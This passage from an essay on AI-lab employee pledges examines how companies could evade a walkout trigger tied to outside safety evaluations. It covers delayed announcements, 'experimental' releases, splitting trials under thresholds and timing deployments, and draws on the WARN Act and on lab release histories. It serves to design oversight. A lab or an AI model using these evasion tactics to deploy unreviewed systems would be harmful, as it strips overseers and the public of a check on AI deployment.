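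The Pentagon has objected even to questions. One of its complaints against Anthropic was that an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the record doesn't show that Anthropic tried to stop it. The department still cited the question among its reasons for treating the company as a threat. A lab that asked for a full audit could expect a harsher response, unless its competitors asked for one too.

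## Choosing the time and size of each step

The sample pledge requires an evaluator's report "before" the company deploys a model and commits signers to stop capabilities work "for three months". The company still chooses when to deploy, in how many stages, and when to tell its staff. Each of these choices can weaken the pledge, even if everyone agrees on what counts as a model, a deployment and a report.

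### Acting first and announcing later

Suppose a lab starts using an unreviewed model for AI research on March 1 and tells its staff 42 days later, on April 12. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for the same length of time before announcing it. The lab met the trigger on March 1, so the signers should walk out, but by April the model may have designed experiments and written training data for its successor. A walkout would punish the company but wouldn't undo any of that work.

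Some signers may then decide that a walkout isn't worth losing three months' pay, particularly if the evaluator's report has since arrived. In the worked example, crossing the line openly leaves the company 50 worse off if a walkout is certain, but becomes worthwhile once the chance of a walkout falls below two-thirds. Signers can keep that chance high by stating beforehand that a late report doesn't cancel the trigger, and that they won't return until the company sets aside whatever the model produced. The company could delete the training data, but its researchers would still know what they had learned.

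A company can also announce the news on a day when few people are paying attention. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) studied 143,583 quarterly earnings announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, 8,166 of them on Fridays. They compared how share prices responded to the best and worst surprises. The immediate response was 15% weaker for Friday announcements than for those on other weekdays, and trading volume was 8% lower. The delayed response over the following months was 70% stronger, as investors caught up.

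Companies may know this. An earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to contain a negative surprise. But the type of company may explain part of the weaker response to Friday announcements, because other researchers found that firms announcing on Friday evenings also get a weaker response on other weekdays.

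A walkout needs enough employees to act together before a deployment, because they can't prevent it afterward, whereas investors who respond late can still sell their shares. DellaVigna and Pollet's estimates imply that at least 60% of investors initially overlooked Friday news, compared with at least 40% on other days. If 100 signers behaved the same way, at most 40 would be ready to act on Friday news and at most 60 on news from another day, so a walkout that needed 60 people could succeed only if the news didn't come on a Friday. Employees probably follow their own company more closely than investors do, so the real difference would be smaller. The signers could remove most of it by starting every walkout on a fixed day, such as the tenth working day after the panel rules.

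### Previews and "experimental" releases

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a safety report. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

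Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, gave a fuller reason on April 3. According to TIME, she said Google used experimental releases to give limited access, collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch. Google would publish the safety tests at that launch, she said. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google changed the label to "preview" on April 16 and published a short model card the same day, 22 days after the release. Details of specific evaluations followed on April 28. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Google as calling it "inaccurate" to suggest that it broke its commitments. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google put off the detailed technical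 report until the 2.5 series was generally available.

Google could also argue that its promise in Seoul to "publicly report" on its models set no deadline. Staged release is a real safety practice, because a small trial can reveal faults that a lab's own tests miss while the company can still withdraw the model. But this justifies a trial with a few hundred testers much better than one open to anyone with a Google account.

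The sample pledge would have depended on outside evaluators rather than Google's own documents. Google told TIME that it gave Britain's AI Security Institute access only after March 25. If the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and no other outsider had reported on it, Google would have met the trigger on the day of release. The public did not learn when the institute got access until late August, about two months after a three-month walkout would have ended.

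Other companies published late in 2025 or not at all, and gave different reasons:

- **OpenAI's Deep Research:** The safety report came 22 days after the release in February. OpenAI said it had already tested the tool rigorously.
- **OpenAI's GPT-4.1:** OpenAI declined to publish a report because this was "not a frontier model".
- **xAI's Grok 4:** The company released it in July without a safety report and did not answer questions about whether one existed, Fortune (2025) reported.

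The problem continued in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, about seven weeks after the model's public beta began. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the model as generally available from April 14, so whether the card was late depends on which date counts as the release. Google's Deep Think update, which came a week before the next model card, may be a similar case.

A safety document can arrive on time and still lack the part that signers need. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in May to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI published a system card even for its June preview of GPT-5.6, but neither that card nor the ones for GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had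 complied with SB 53, and that its Preparedness Framework, which it did apply to the models, remained the foundation of its approach.

Chinese developers rarely publish such results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that nine leading companies had released 857 models since 2021 and had published safety results for 31 of them, including only nine at or before launch. The companies may have tested others privately.

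California's SB 53 may leave it unclear when a preview needs a transparency report. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law requires one for each released model. But its exception for access meant for developing or evaluating a model might cover some previews, since Doshi described Google's experimental releases in similar terms. A lab would struggle to defend that reading for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but might succeed for a trial with a few thousand customers. Signers can avoid the argument by counting the people who have access, whatever the lab calls the release.

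### Splitting a rollout into small steps

When a lab releases models frequently, signers have no obvious moment to act. Shao (2026) reports that Google released four of its small Gemini Flash models in 106 days in 2026, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash came three weeks after its predecessor. Google had good commercial reasons for this pace, but a lab could also use small steps to stay below a limit. If a pledge allowed trials with up to 25 people, the lab could run repeated trials with 20 people each.

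US labor law deals with the same problem in layoffs. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A mass layoff generally means that at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff. Employers could otherwise avoid giving notice by dismissing people in smaller groups, so the Act adds together groups that lose their jobs within any 90 days, unless the employer shows that the layoffs had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act.

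Under the Labor Department's WARN Act rules (eCFR), employers should look 90 days ahead and 90 days back, counting job cuts "both taken and planned". The law firm Parker Poe (2025) warns that a new layoff can bring an earlier one under the Act after it is too late to give the first group notice.

An employer can still wait between layoffs. In *Morton v. The Vanderbilt University* (2016), Vanderbilt dismissed 194 people on July 1, 2013. On September 17 it told another 279 to hand in their badges and leave, but kept paying them until November 16. Both sides agreed that the total would reach 500 if the second group had lost their jobs in September, 78 days after the first. The Sixth Circuit ruled that their employment lasted until the pay stopped, 138 days after the first layoffs, and added that "there is nothing illegal about an employer spacing out layoffs". By giving the second group 60 days'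 paid notice, Vanderbilt had moved their job losses outside the period that would have entitled the first group to notice.

Layoffs affecting fewer than 50 people rose from 38% of layoffs in 2015 to 51% in 2025, according to data from the jobs website Glassdoor cited in Axios' *It's a rolling layoff world* (2025). ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists avoiding the WARN Act among the reasons for small layoffs. The data can't show how often employers do this, because it comes from WARN notices, which omit any layoff kept small enough to avoid reporting.

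### Adding the trials together

The signers could adapt the rule by adding up everyone who joins a trial of an unreviewed model within any 90 days. A total above 25 would count as deployment, unless the company showed that the trials had separate purposes and weren't meant to avoid the limit. Suppose a lab starts a trial with 20 people on January 4, 2027, and later runs another with 20 different people:

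| Second trial | Days after the first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 15 | 42 | Caught, with 40 people in 90 days |
| April 5 | 91 | Missed, with only 20 people in any 90 days |
| April 12, after the lab chose the participants on March 29 | 98 from first use, 84 from the decision | Missed if the pledge counts from first use, caught if it counts from the decision |

A lab that started a new trial every 91 days would have given 80 people access by October 4 without exceeding the limit. The clause borrowed from the step transaction doctrine, which treats steps in a single plan as one step, would cover these trials if the signers obtained the schedule. The signers could apply the 90-day rule with only the dates, so using both rules would leave fewer gaps.

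Counting everyone who has used the model since the evaluator's last report would be better still. The WARN Act needs a time limit because unrelated job cuts would otherwise eventually push a large employer past 500, but a lab doesn't need one because it can reset the count by getting a report. This method would catch all three second trials in the table. But a head count wouldn't limit how much work the model does, so signers should also restrict what participants may use it for.

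Under the Act, if an employer announces a layoff of six months or less and then extends it, the layoff also generally counts as a job loss from its first day. A pledge could likewise allow a two-week trial but treat it as deployment from the first day if it ran longer. The company would then have to end the trial or get the report, whatever it called the release.

### Waiting out the pledge

A company that knows how long a walkout will last can choose when to face it. Researchers may have less to do during a long training run, so a walkout then would do the company less harm. If L fell from 150 to 90, the company would gain 10 by crossing the line openly instead of losing 50. When the signers returned after three months, the company would still be using the unreviewed model.

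The signers could instead stay out for three months or until the report arrived, whichever was longer. The company would find the cost harder to calculate, but the signers would risk more pay, and a slow evaluator could prolong the walkout. A six-month maximum would limit that risk, although it would again give the company a maximum cost to plan for.

An expiry date creates a similar loophole. Suppose a pledge expires on January 15, 2028, and a lab finishes training a model on December 1. The lab could wait 46 days and deploy it on January 16 without a report. A pledge that covered every model trained before the expiry date would prevent this. The signers should also vote on renewal several months early, so that the lab can't plan on the pledge lapsing.

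The company also knows when its employees have the most to lose by quitting. If a large block of shares vests (becomes the employee's to keep) on February 20, someone who quits on February 13 gives up far more than someone who quits a week later. There is no public evidence that a lab has timed a release to fall just before a vesting date. The panel could protect signers by choosing a start date up to 30 days after its ruling, but that would give the company up to another month with the model.

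### Notice, and triggers based on a plan

Signers could avoid many of these problems by requiring the company to announce each new model before using it. The WARN Act's 60-day notice period would be hard to apply to AI. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, so 60 days' notice would have been due on July 4, more than five weeks before the previous version came out. Thirty days' notice would give the panel its 14 days to rule and the signers another 16 to prepare.

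A lab can give notice even if it can't predict exactly when a model will be ready. The Labor Department's rules let employers name a 14-day period instead of an exact date, and make a notice conditional on a definite event. A lab could similarly announce that if training ends by March 1, research use will begin in the two weeks starting April 5. A company might also object that notice would reveal its plans to rivals, but labs can disclose a model before releasing it, as Anthropic did in a risk report covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

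Under the WARN Act, a court can't stop a layoff and can award at most 60 days' back pay, so an employer can in effect pay to skip the notice. A pledge should therefore make missing notice a trigger in itself:

> The company must tell us 30 days before anyone uses a new model, except to test it or make it safer. If it gives no notice, or if more than 25 people join trials before an outside evaluator has reported, we will stop capabilities work for three months or until the report arrives, whichever is longer, up to six months. A late report does not cancel this promise, which covers every model trained before the pledge expires.

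A trigger could also take effect as soon as the company decides or plans to deploy a model, while a refusal could still prevent the deployment. But employees may not hear of the decision in time, as many at Google didn't with the Pentagon contract. A company could also keep its plans informal until the last moment, so signers would do better to tie the trigger to actions such as reserving chips or granting staff access.

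Plans also change, so signers might walk out over a plan that the company would have dropped, or delayed until the report arrived. If that risk raised r to 0.25, staying back would be worth −37.5 to the company in the worked example, which is worse than the −22.5 it could expect from the detour with q at 0.75.

A plan could instead call for a smaller refusal. Until the panel ruled, signers would decline only the tasks needed to put that model to use, such as connecting it to the lab's training code. If the company lost 10 instead of 150 from a mistaken refusal, staying back would be worth −2.5, and the company would again prefer it to the detour. This would work only if the people assigned to those tasks had signed, and a company with a public list of signers could assign the work to people who hadn't.
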